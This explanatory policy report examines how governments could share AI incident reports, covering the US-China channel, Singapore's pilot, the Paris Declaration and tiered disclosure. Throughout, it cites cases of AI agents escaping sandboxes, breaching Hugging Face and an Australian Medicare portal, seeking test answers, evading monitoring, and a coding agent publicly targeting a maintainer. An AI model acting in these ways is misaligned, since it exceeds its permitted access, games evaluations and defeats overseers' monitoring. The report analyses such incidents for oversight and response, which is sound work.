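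Each government published its own version of the agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two texts are very short and almost identical. Under both, the countries will hold a dialogue on risks and benefits and establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text refers to "SI incidents", where "SI" stands for superintelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents", although the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term. This may be only a difference in vocabulary, but if American officials took "SI" to mean just the most advanced models, only the Chinese wording would cover an accident with an ordinary chatbot.

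Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out the next morning that nobody knew which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, but by November he was describing prompt notice of a serious incident involving a government's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what either should do after an alert.

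In November, Bessent described an arrangement in which each government would report on its own country's companies. Those are the reports a government has most reason to withhold from a rival.

The two governments were also disputing whether Chinese firms had copied American models. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models and train their own models on it, a process called distillation. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). American officials who believe the accusation will expect anything they tell China about an unreleased model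 to reach the developer's competitors. In the disclosure example, they would give heavy weight to the rival's gain and send very little detail.

China has its own reasons to be cautious about sharing reports. After the leaders' next meeting, in November, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips a few days earlier. If China reported a serious accident, American officials could cite it as another argument for such restrictions. China would then be penalised for reporting, much as countries that report disease outbreaks can face trade barriers. The US also kept chips out of the September proposal, which ruled out the concession that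 China would probably value most in return for candid reports.

China doesn't treat the channel as a substitute for wider arrangements either. When a reporter asked whether the deal reflected American preferences for a narrow system of alerts, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

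### When would either side use it?

The case for the channel is strongest when an accident looks like an attack. Suppose American AI agents broke into a Chinese government network during a test. If China traced the intrusion to the United States, it might retaliate, and an early American warning could prevent that. The US would then gain more than it lost by sending the warning (b would exceed c), so it would have reason to send it even if China never sent one back. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that either side could mistake a technical event for an attack unless both share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond.

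Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made a similar argument for the channel to Lim and Kok, saying that the two countries need only recognise shared vulnerabilities, not trust each other first. Named contacts, agreed types of incident and emergency procedures would help them establish the facts and each other's intentions early in a crisis.

An attacker would also say it was an accident. By Fearon's reasoning, China would therefore ignore the message unless it contained something China could check, such as the internet addresses the agents were using or a way to shut them out. These details mainly help the defender and reveal little about how the model works, so rivals could share them more easily than an explanation of why the agents escaped. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that give away nothing sensitive, but warns that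 distrust could hold up even these.

Earlier direct lines between the US and China have not always worked. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the two governments can easily set up the new mechanism but wonders whether they will use it effectively. Harjani also notes that companies have no part in it. This is a serious gap on the American side, because federal officials have no firm legal right to be told about breakouts and can't send an alert about one they don't know of.

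Regular contact might make officials more likely to call each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. So far the contact has been irregular. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). They promised another round for November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release. A week later, the two sides had not announced a separate date for the dialogue.

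Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. They agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Bessent said they wanted a human involved in any major military decision. A week before the summit, the governments were still developing the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). AsiaOne's account of the meeting mentions neither the channel nor a session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held the promised session.

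The two governments went from proposal to agreement in less than a week. Fearon would expect such a quick agreement when the terms are too vague to be worth fighting over. Perhaps the governments are now bargaining hard over thresholds and procedures in private. If so, a delay would be a better sign than another quick announcement.

### The September call and Singapore's pilot

On 21 September the European Commission and 22 countries jointly called for control of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. They urged companies to test models before release and accept independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, and asked UN members to consider creating an international institution, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

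A country with no frontier laboratory can easily endorse such a request, because it would receive far more reports than it wrote. Its endorsement is weak evidence that it would report a failure of its own.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a more specific plan on 28 October at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. He said that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also encounter serious failures and near misses. Existing reporting rules don't cover many of these. Under his plan, interested countries would agree on categories of incident and on what to record, then look for secure ways to collect and exchange the reports. "This will allow us to test what works," Wong said, as quoted in AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot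 to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

When reports also come from users, states other than the leading one have more to contribute. In the earlier ten-state example, the leading state supplied eight of the ten reports, far more than the quarter at which it would break even. Suppose every state, including the leading one, also sends four user reports, and that each is worth as much as a laboratory report and loses its sender as much. The pool then holds 50 reports, of which the leading state supplies 12, or 24 per cent. It gains 50 and loses 48, so it is slightly better off in the pool. If a user report had half the worth and caused half the loss, each state would have to supply eight for the same result.

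Real reports from users could be much less valuable than that. A hospital that sees an AI agent delete its files can describe the damage, but usually can't say what in the model's training caused it. Several countries may also report the same fault in the same product. On the other hand, a government that reports a failure of a foreign company's model protects its own citizens and embarrasses only the foreign firm. It may lose so little that it would report without being promised anything in return, unless it feared annoying the country where the firm is based.

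Participation in Wong's plan would be voluntary, with no penalties. Smaller groups of countries could lead particular tasks, and any exchange would respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities. Small groups help because a government can be franker when it trusts every reader. The allowance for sensitivities would let a government join and still leave out the details that others most need, but some governments may not join without it.

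Finland and Norway announced after the meeting that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion. They set no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

### The Paris Declaration

Nine governments signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States, China and Singapore did not sign. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, signed too, but Google and Meta did not.

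The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) deals with incidents under the last of its three main commitments. The signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They want to agree on how to classify incidents and to build rapid alerts on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. The information would cover "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm. This is broad enough to include an AI breakout that injured nobody, which California's law may not cover.

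The wording is weaker on exchanges between governments. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information among governments, among companies, and between the two. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they have not promised to create one. They make firmer commitments elsewhere. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format, and policymakers commit to offering whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.

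This contrast fits the disclosure models, since non-sensitive results are by definition those a government loses little by sharing. But the evidence is thin, because diplomats weaken wording for many reasons, including lack of time, and the same sentence had to suit both companies and governments.

The whistleblower channels could do more to encourage incident sharing than the passage about incident sharing itself. In the contribution game, a government's incentive to report depends heavily on the chance that others will discover what it withholds. An employee who knows about a hidden breakout could raise that chance without a foreign inspector entering the laboratory. But the employee's own government would normally hear first and could keep the information secret.

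Another passage in the declaration could discourage reporting. In it, the policymakers recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Victims need such rules, but a company that describes how its AI agents harmed people abroad may be giving them evidence for a claim against it. The declaration contains no safe harbour for companies or governments that report early.

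With OpenAI and Anthropic taking part, the other signatories could get reports on American models without going through the US government. This is plausible because both companies had already told the European Commission about breakouts. But a company can choose what to include, and the US government could object if the details concerned national security.

### The Medicare breach as a test

OpenAI told Australia by email that its agent had breached the Medicare statistics portal, but the prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach until 92 days after it happened. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes.

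| Stage | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it (19 June to 12 August) | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring of agents |
| From OpenAI's record to its email (12 August to 10 September) | At least 29 days | A duty to warn the victim or a government |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute (10 to 19 September) | 9 days | A known contact in Australia |

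*Calculated from the dates in the tabled correspondence.*

A channel between the American and Australian governments could not have shortened the first delay, which was the longest. It could have shortened the second, but only if OpenAI had told a US agency promptly. The last delay is the easiest to fix, because a published list of contacts would have given OpenAI a better place to write than an address meant for public tips.

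The case doesn't show whether the US government would have warned Australia, because the flow of information failed before any government had to make that choice. The US probably would have, because the two allies already exchange much more sensitive information and the warning concerned a flaw in an Australian server.

The same delays would have been more dangerous if the victim had been a Chinese ministry. China might have spotted an American intrusion in June, but OpenAI apparently didn't record its own breach until weeks later. An American official using the channel in July would have had nothing to report. The channel might still have helped, because China could have used it to ask about the intrusion and prompt the US government to question OpenAI. But the published texts don't provide for such requests, and a government might hesitate to reveal that it had noticed an intrusion.

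Several of the new initiatives would cover a breach like this one. It is an AI control incident in the Paris Declaration's terms, and Australia could have reported it from the victim's side under a scheme like Wong's. Instead, the Australian government gave its account to its own parliament, where anyone, including other governments, can read it for free.

### The AI Incident Database

In 2018, Sean McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. McGregor expected companies and governments to collect and share their own incident reports, making the database one part of a larger network. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this network "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

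Journalists and researchers use the database, and the OECD drew on it for a common reporting framework. But the organisations that know most about each failure contribute too little to it.

McGregor blames legal liability for the companies' silence. To win damages, a plaintiff has to show harm, and an incident report is a record of harm that a court can order the company to hand over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. Companies collect complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in their models, but avoid calling them "incidents".

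This explanation involves almost no free-riding. A company that feared lawsuits would keep quiet even if every competitor reported, and denying it access to the database would not change that. But the database is open to everyone, so nobody has tested whether companies would contribute more if only contributors could read it.

McGregor thinks governments hold back for a related reason. They have long collected reports on software vulnerabilities, which most people consider useful to both business and the public. Collecting reports of harm meets political resistance because it can increase the liability of powerful companies. McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, label them as such, and broaden the scope later. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting, beginning with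 voluntary steps, which might give the federal government more to share.

McGregor wrote this three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, and governments have since moved toward that advice. Bessent spoke of threats to national security, and the Paris signatories mention cyber incidents first. Labeling AI incidents a security matter should help allies share reports, because their agencies already have secure contacts and know how to use them. It may discourage sharing between rivals, since each side wants to hide security information from the other more than anything else.

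The American service for sharing cyber threat data had few contributors, even though its participants were on friendly terms and its purpose was uncontroversial. McGregor's advice may get governments to start collecting reports, but it gives them little reason to send any abroad.

### Have governments exchanged any reports?

Nothing published about the four initiatives describes one government sending an incident report to another. In the known cases, companies told governments directly, and companies also publish some incidents. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI introduced a framework on 16 September for tracking and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports of worrying behaviour. Any government could read those reports without offering anything in return.

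The lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that allies have not shared reports, because confidential exchanges would not be visible. Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain could have compared notes on the summer's breakouts without telling anyone. Cybersecurity agencies could also have shared a flaw exploited by an AI agent by reporting it as an ordinary software vulnerability, without mentioning AI. Such warnings would provide much of the expected benefit of an incident pool, although nobody could count them afterwards.

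The lack of any known report between the United States and China is slightly more informative, because the channel was still under development in mid-November. But the agreement was less than two months old, and perhaps nothing had happened in that time that either side considered serious enough to report.

Governments' promises to share information don't reliably predict what they will do. Many of the declarations due under the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, are missing. Outsiders know this because the UN lists which governments have filed. The nuclear agencies publish yearly totals of the reports they receive, but none of the four AI initiatives has announced plans to publish even a count of the reports it receives.

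## Proposals for conditional access and tiered reports

None of the four initiatives settles who may read a report, how much of it they may see, or what they must provide in return. Researchers and industry groups have proposed answers, mostly for companies rather than governments. Each proposal addresses a particular loss or temptation, so the models and the records of other reporting schemes give some indication of whether it would work between states.

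### Sorting information by sensitivity

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American AI safety institutes (AISIs) should tell the International Network of AISIs, a group of government bodies that study and test advanced models. For each kind of information, an official would ask whether it might be proprietary and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security.

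| Class | Answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | No to both | Definitions of AI incidents, standards for testing models, testing software |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | At least one unclear, neither yes | Test results shared after a model's release, forecasts of AI capabilities |
| "High Trust": don't share with the network | Yes to either | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, test results shared before release |

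*Adapted from Thurnherr.*

These classes limit what a rival could learn. They also protect an institute's relations with the companies that confide in it.

The biological, nuclear and cybersecurity schemes support the basic idea, because members of all three shared more readily with narrower audiences. But the class that governments would share by default contains definitions of incidents but no actual incidents. A full account of the Hugging Face breach would probably fall in the most restricted class, so governments could follow the scheme fully without ever exchanging a report. To avoid this, Thurnherr suggests that governments could share less detailed reports widely or full ones with trusted allies, and that researchers should split the broad categories into finer ones.

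Officials would also need to revisit the two questions over time, because a report on a software flaw could leave the restricted class within weeks, once most users had installed a fix.

Shared definitions are still worth having. Many experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) thought existing definitions of dangerous AI capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report too much if they fear liability for staying silent, or too little if they doubt the legal protections would cover them. A clear definition would also make it easier to recognise when a government is withholding reports from other governments, because a state could no longer argue that a breakout was not an incident.

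### Sorting incidents by severity

Governments could instead sort incidents by how urgently other countries need to know about them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for officials to apply in order. The first two exclude events that AI did not help to cause and events outside the agreed scope, such as military ones. The third identifies three kinds of event to escalate immediately, even before any harm occurs: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control over an AI system. The remaining criteria cover patterns of related events, the severity of the harm, its spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

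Incidents fall into three classes. Governments coordinate their response to those marked "escalate", share information or offer support for those marked "alert", and take no international action on those marked "discard".

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and classed five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". An espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code against several countries qualified for immediate escalation. An incident in which an AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer for rejecting its work qualified only for an alert.

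The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events but less well for harms that build up gradually. At the peak of one incident, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. No single image was severe enough to escalate, so the researchers had to assess the images as a group. Even then, the harm did not reach the "severe" level in any one category of their scale, which suggests that the decision to escalate rested partly on judgement. Psychological harm from chatbots happens in many countries all the time, so a rule based on cross-border harm would either trigger permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting an abnormal rise in such harm instead, but nobody yet has the data to establish a normal level.

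Ten incidents are a small sample, and other assessors might have classed some of them differently. For breakouts, though, the immediate trigger is the most useful part. The Hugging Face breach would qualify as a loss of control even though it injured nobody. Officials would not first have to judge whether it had raised the risk of a catastrophe, a judgement that California's law requires. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, defend acting before anyone confirms harm because there is little time to intervene and no single organisation sees the whole chain of events. WHO similarly requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

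Although a fixed trigger leaves a government fewer excuses for silence, it doesn't reduce the disadvantages of reporting. Officials also have to know that the trigger applies, but developers usually see the danger first and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least incentive to report it.

### Access in return for reports

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) suggest that an exchange could make access conditional to prevent free-riding, either by charging membership fees or by tying the benefits of access to reporting duties. They drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second most important priority in AI security. Their proposal is for American companies and agencies, which a court can hold to a contract, but governments sharing reports with each other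 would have to enforce the condition themselves.

The simplest condition is a minimum number of reports, and it would be easy to abuse. Suppose the ten-state pool requires one report per period. A state hides its real incident and sends a trivial report, which gives the others no useful information and lowers its own payoff by 0.5. If the other nine report honestly, that state's payoff is 8.5 instead of the 6 it would get by being honest. If all ten send trivial reports, each loses 0.5 and would be better off without a pool. Trivial reports can also do harm that these payoffs don't include. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that reports of little value can bury the ones that need action. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

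Somebody would therefore have to judge the quality of each report. Readers could rate the reports, but they might give a rival a low rating or retaliate for one they had received. An independent assessor would be fairer, but it could check a report's accuracy only with access to the developer's records.

A minimum number of reports would also shut out states that have no incidents, or tempt them to invent some. The pool could avoid this by assessing each member's reporting system instead. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) contains suitable criteria, which cover whether a country has an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, formal arrangements for sharing the information, and records of reports received and acted on. A country with no AI developers could meet all of these criteria, and could also declare each year that it had nothing to report.

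The tax standard shows the weakness of this approach. Nearly all jurisdictions had the right laws, but reviewers found that far fewer made their banks comply. Similarly, a government with an excellent reporting system could still withhold its most embarrassing incident from the pool. Assessors could reduce this risk by picking a few known incidents each year, such as ones that journalists had uncovered, and checking whether the government had reported them. This would test only incidents that became public, but governments wouldn't know in advance which ones would.

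Conditional access has the same limits as expulsion. Members would still want to warn outsiders about urgent dangers, and the leading state would lose almost nothing if the others shut it out.

### What could states without AI laboratories contribute?

The leading state might stay if other members supplied something besides reports of laboratory accidents. In the example where it had eight of the ten incidents, it lost 22 per period, so the other nine members would each have to provide benefits worth about 2.4 per period to offset this loss.

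Reports from users are one candidate for sharing, and Singapore's proposed pilot would collect them. Early tools for collecting such reports already exist. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe FLARE-AI, which lets anyone report a flaw in any general-purpose AI. It is designed to send a single report to everyone who needs it, but so far only a few organisations receive reports.

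Other governments can't get much in exchange for user reports, however. Users want faults fixed, so they have a reason to report them directly to the American developer, and the US government doesn't have to offer anything for its companies to receive that information. Other governments could withhold the reports to strengthen their bargaining position, but their own citizens would then have to live with the faults for longer.

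Testing and analysis are better suited to an exchange, because they take skilled work that a government can decline to do. Thurnherr expects that if the British and American institutes share their testing software and research plans, other institutes will be able to take on part of the work. After a breakout, an institute in a smaller country could check whether other sandbox software has the same flaw, or whether models already on sale behave the same way. It couldn't study the unreleased model that escaped unless the developer gave it access, and Thurnherr puts that kind of access in the most restricted class.

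In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, former UN official Gabriel Accascina suggests that UN bodies ask an industry-run exchange for its general lessons and, in return, offer to distribute them and train people to use them. This would help countries that lack staff but would do little for the United States.

### Who should hold the full report?

A government may report more freely if a trusted custodian is the only party that sees its full reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) proposes a federal hub that would take confidential reports from companies and let only its own staff know which companies had reported. O'Brien and colleagues propose a coordinator inside the US government that would receive evidence of dangerous AI capabilities and pass it to the agencies able to respond.

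Contributors from Hugging Face, Nvidia, Cisco and other companies have drafted a similar plan for industry, a confidential exchange for AI security incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) asked for comments on the plan on 4 August 2026, 19 days after Hugging Face disclosed its breach. Members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

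A custodian could remove the company's name before passing a report on, but this would protect governments less than companies. The companies behind the 2026 breakouts are all American, so an anonymous account of agents escaping from a frontier laboratory would still point to the United States. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that even a form without names or narrative can identify the reporter if it contains a rare combination of categories. Each category therefore has to be broad enough to cover a fair number of reports. Serious breakouts have been so few that categories this broad might hide what other developers need to learn.

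The custodian would mainly help a government by keeping its full report and sending each reader only the parts that reader needs. Carnegie and Carson found that states gave nuclear inspectors more intelligence as protections improved, which supports this, although those states were exposing other states' violations. A custodian could also solve a problem that weakened the American service for sharing information about cyber threats, whose members couldn't tell who had contributed. The custodian would know who had, so it could announce which states had met their duties without revealing what any of them had sent.

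Governments would then have to agree on whom to trust with the reports. Accascina points to the US system for reporting near misses in aviation. Pilots send their reports to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, and NASA can't punish them and has no commercial stake. The draft for the industry's exchange lets governments take part only as observers without control. That may reassure companies, but a foreign government has little reason to hand its secrets to a body close to American industry.

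### Protection from penalties and help with reporting

Once a custodian has withheld a report from people who might misuse it, limits on use can restrain the people who do read it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had such limits since March 2025, when they agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A company that receives information may use it only for listed purposes, such as testing models for safety or detecting attacks. The forum says this has led to concrete improvements in safety and security, though that is the industry's own assessment.

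Governments could make a similar promise to use each other's reports for repairs and testing, but not for fines or trade restrictions. In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, even a partial promise can be enough to make reporting worthwhile. With the starting numbers used earlier, aid is worth 18 and a silent state faces precautionary sanctions of 5, so a state does better by reporting once the sanctions on a reporting state fall from 25 to below 23.

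The promise would be hard to keep. A regulator that reads about a breakout can't forget it, and may look for the same facts elsewhere to act on them. Governments also closed their borders to South Africa despite having accepted limits on border closures. A narrower promise not to use the report itself as evidence would be easier to believe, and would leave regulators free to act on what they learned from other sources.

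American pilots get somewhat more than this, since a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation receives limited immunity. Accascina considers this immunity central to the system's success. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on the article, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the same deal after the summer's breakouts. Flores also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it. The comparison suggests that immunity works best where outsiders are likely to discover the violation anyway, because the person responsible then has more to gain by reporting it.

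Protection doesn't help a government that lacks the staff to write a report. Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends forms that require very little information but accept as much as possible. Governments could also report in stages. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU's code of practice gives companies between 2 and 15 days to file a first report, depending on severity. Companies then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause.

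The custodian's staff could even write a small country's report for it after a telephone interview. This offer would also help distinguish governments that can't report from those that don't want to. If a government turned down free help and still reported nothing, the others could reasonably suspect it was unwilling.

### Narrow warnings between rivals

The United States and China are unlikely to accept a custodian, outside assessors or a duty to report, so proposals for the two countries require much less.

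Participants in a 2023 workshop hosted by OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, discussed hotlines and incident sharing as ways for rivals to avoid misunderstandings. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports that the participants left three questions open: what counts as an incident, why anyone would take part, and how to ensure accurate reports while protecting intellectual property and privacy. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) argued for a direct line between the two governments.

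*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* would have each government report within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. A short summary would describe the failure, its effects, whether it was under control, and what would happen next. Reporting would be voluntary and confidential, and would carry no penalty.

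These thresholds are very low. A crash in which a self-driving car seriously injured two people would qualify, while the Hugging Face breach might not, because it hurt nobody and the size of the losses is unclear. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) uses a far higher threshold of at least billions of dollars of damage, which fits both a Chinese disaster plan and California's definition of catastrophic risk. Agreement might be easier at that level, but the channel would then go unused in almost every event that could help officials learn how to use it. A trigger based on loss of control would cover breakouts that either threshold could miss.

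The summary would also include a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and limits. The card is often already public for a product on sale, but for an unreleased model it could be the most sensitive part of the report, so a government would probably leave it out.

Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recommend a voluntary channel for sharing technical facts about common dangers, such as malfunctions and the theft of models by criminals. The channel would exclude attacks clearly attributable to a state. However, a warning would be most useful in the first hours of an incident, when officials may not yet know whether it is an accident or an attack.

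Their main concern is that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has in the past. They think this is less likely if both governments feel equally at risk, and they see some signs that both do. The Trump administration tightened oversight of frontier models after Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model, and in 2025 China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

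A narrow channel reduces what each side reveals, but the record of US–China hotlines gives reason to doubt that both sides would use it. Chinese officials didn't answer American calls after a collision between military aircraft in 2001, and the Chinese military refused a call in 2023 after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. One researcher cited by Shoker and colleagues attributes the refusal to officials' fear of being blamed for a mistake. If so, a promise from the other country can't remove the obstacle, because the officials fear being penalized by their own government.

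Elmgren and Koh propose placing the channel in civilian agencies, because disputes often disrupt military contacts first, and having officials use it regularly for minor matters. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose standing talks modelled on the two countries' regular meetings about military encounters at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, share routine information, set procedures for warnings and review incidents afterwards. Each side could use the reviews to ask why a warning had not arrived, though rivals are unlikely to have a much stronger means of enforcement.

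Some American critics worry that such talks could drift towards enforceable limits on AI. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talking but warns against such limits, which it thinks other countries would exploit to catch up. A voluntary channel for warnings would not limit anyone's AI, so this objection applies more to later stages. A more immediate danger is that nobody competent will receive the warnings. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, an agreement between leaders creates "a channel rather than a process".

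### The Hugging Face breach in three versions

The table combines these ideas in three versions of a report on the breach. Any government could receive the warning, pool members would also get a technical report, and a few trusted allies would get the full report.

| Field | Warning | Technical report | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Start of the attack, and whether it continues | How the agents got from the sandbox to Hugging Face | Company logs |
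| Affected systems | Owners who need to act | Kinds of system and data the agents reached | Weaknesses that remain |
| Software flaw | Product affected, and how to protect it | How the flaw works, once most users have a fix | How the agents found it |
| Models | That AI agents were responsible | That one model was unreleased and its safeguards were off | What the unreleased model can do |
| Prompts and incentives | Nothing | That the agents were looking for test answers | The prompts and the scoring |
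| Detection | Signs that other network owners can look for | What kind of monitoring worked, and how quickly | How the agents avoided monitoring |
| Earlier warning signs | Nothing | Whether similar events came first | Internal records of those events |
| Repairs | Steps for victims | Changes to the sandbox | Plans for further tests |
| **What recipients owe** | A staffed contact point, and news of any related intrusion | A sound reporting system, a yearly declaration, and no use of the report in fines or trade measures | Comparable reports or testing work, agreed security rules, and no onward sharing |

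*An illustration of how governments could divide one report.*

Governments need to give little in return for the warning because the sender wants everyone to act on it. Both China and Australia would receive it. Access to the technical report depends on a government's reporting system, so a member without AI developers could qualify. Allies who receive the full report owe something closer to specific reciprocity, but they can contribute testing if they have no breakouts of their own to report.

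The three versions match the levels of detail in the disclosure example, where low detail suited a distrusted rival, medium detail a less trusted partner and full detail a close ally.

The full report is the tier most likely to fail. In that example, full detail was worth only slightly more than medium detail to a government dealing with an ally, while a leak to a distrusted rival would do great damage. With those invented numbers, the government should withhold the full version if the chance of such a leak is above about 1.4 per cent. Allies that share intelligence may be able to keep the risk below that level, but each additional recipient makes this harder.

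Much of what the middle column contains has since become public, so the US government could have shared it with pool members without giving up much. It would first have needed the facts from OpenAI, and it had no firm right to demand them. But Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause, so a government in touch with Hugging Face could have shared the signs of attack without knowing who was responsible.

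### Would governments classify the useful parts upwards?

Tiers give every government a respectable way to withhold information. A government can put the flaw, the method of detection and the warning signs in the full report, send everyone else a few uninformative sentences, and still claim to have reported. Existing schemes suggest that this would happen. Most parties to the Biological Weapons Convention keep their declarations from the public. Members of the proposed industry exchange would publish preliminary reports within 30 days, but only "subject to security" limits, according to the draft quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

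One reply is that thin reports can be better than none. Suppose every state in the ten-state pool puts so much detail in its restricted tiers that its report is worth half as much to each member (b = 0.5), but the loss from sending it falls by three-quarters (c = 1). Each state then gains 4 per period, compared with 6 from full reports and 0 if no state reports. Cooperation is also easier to sustain, because the weight a government must put on the future to keep reporting falls from 0.83 to 0.56 if members discover one withheld report in ten.

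Tiered reports benefit the pool only if the thin ones are useful enough. If thin reports were worth only a tenth as much as full ones, the pool would gain nothing. For example, a summary that left out the weakness in Australia's Medicare server would not have helped anyone there find the intrusion.

Governments could agree on fields that every warning must include, such as the product affected and how to protect it. A sender could still lie or leave a field blank, but recipients would notice the blank. Required fields work best for information that mainly helps defenders, because governments have the least reason to hide it.

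For everything else, Accascina proposes a rule that individual reports stay confidential and their lessons become public, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The organisation that had the incident can point out risks, but it can't be the only judge of what is safe to publish. Applied to governments, the rule would let a custodian move the description of a flaw down a tier after users had installed the fix. The custodian could also publish how many fields each state had classified upwards, which would expose habitual secrecy without disclosing what those fields contain.

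Members could go further and let each state read only the tiers it contributes to. A government that put everything useful in the full report would then have little access to other states' technical reports. This penalty would matter little to the United States, because it has the least to learn from those reports.

A custodian needs the complete report to review its classification. Allies might share it, but rivals almost certainly would not. The United States and China could probably adopt only one of these safeguards, the agreed minimum content of a warning, so the list of required fields would deserve more of their negotiators' time than the more detailed tiers.
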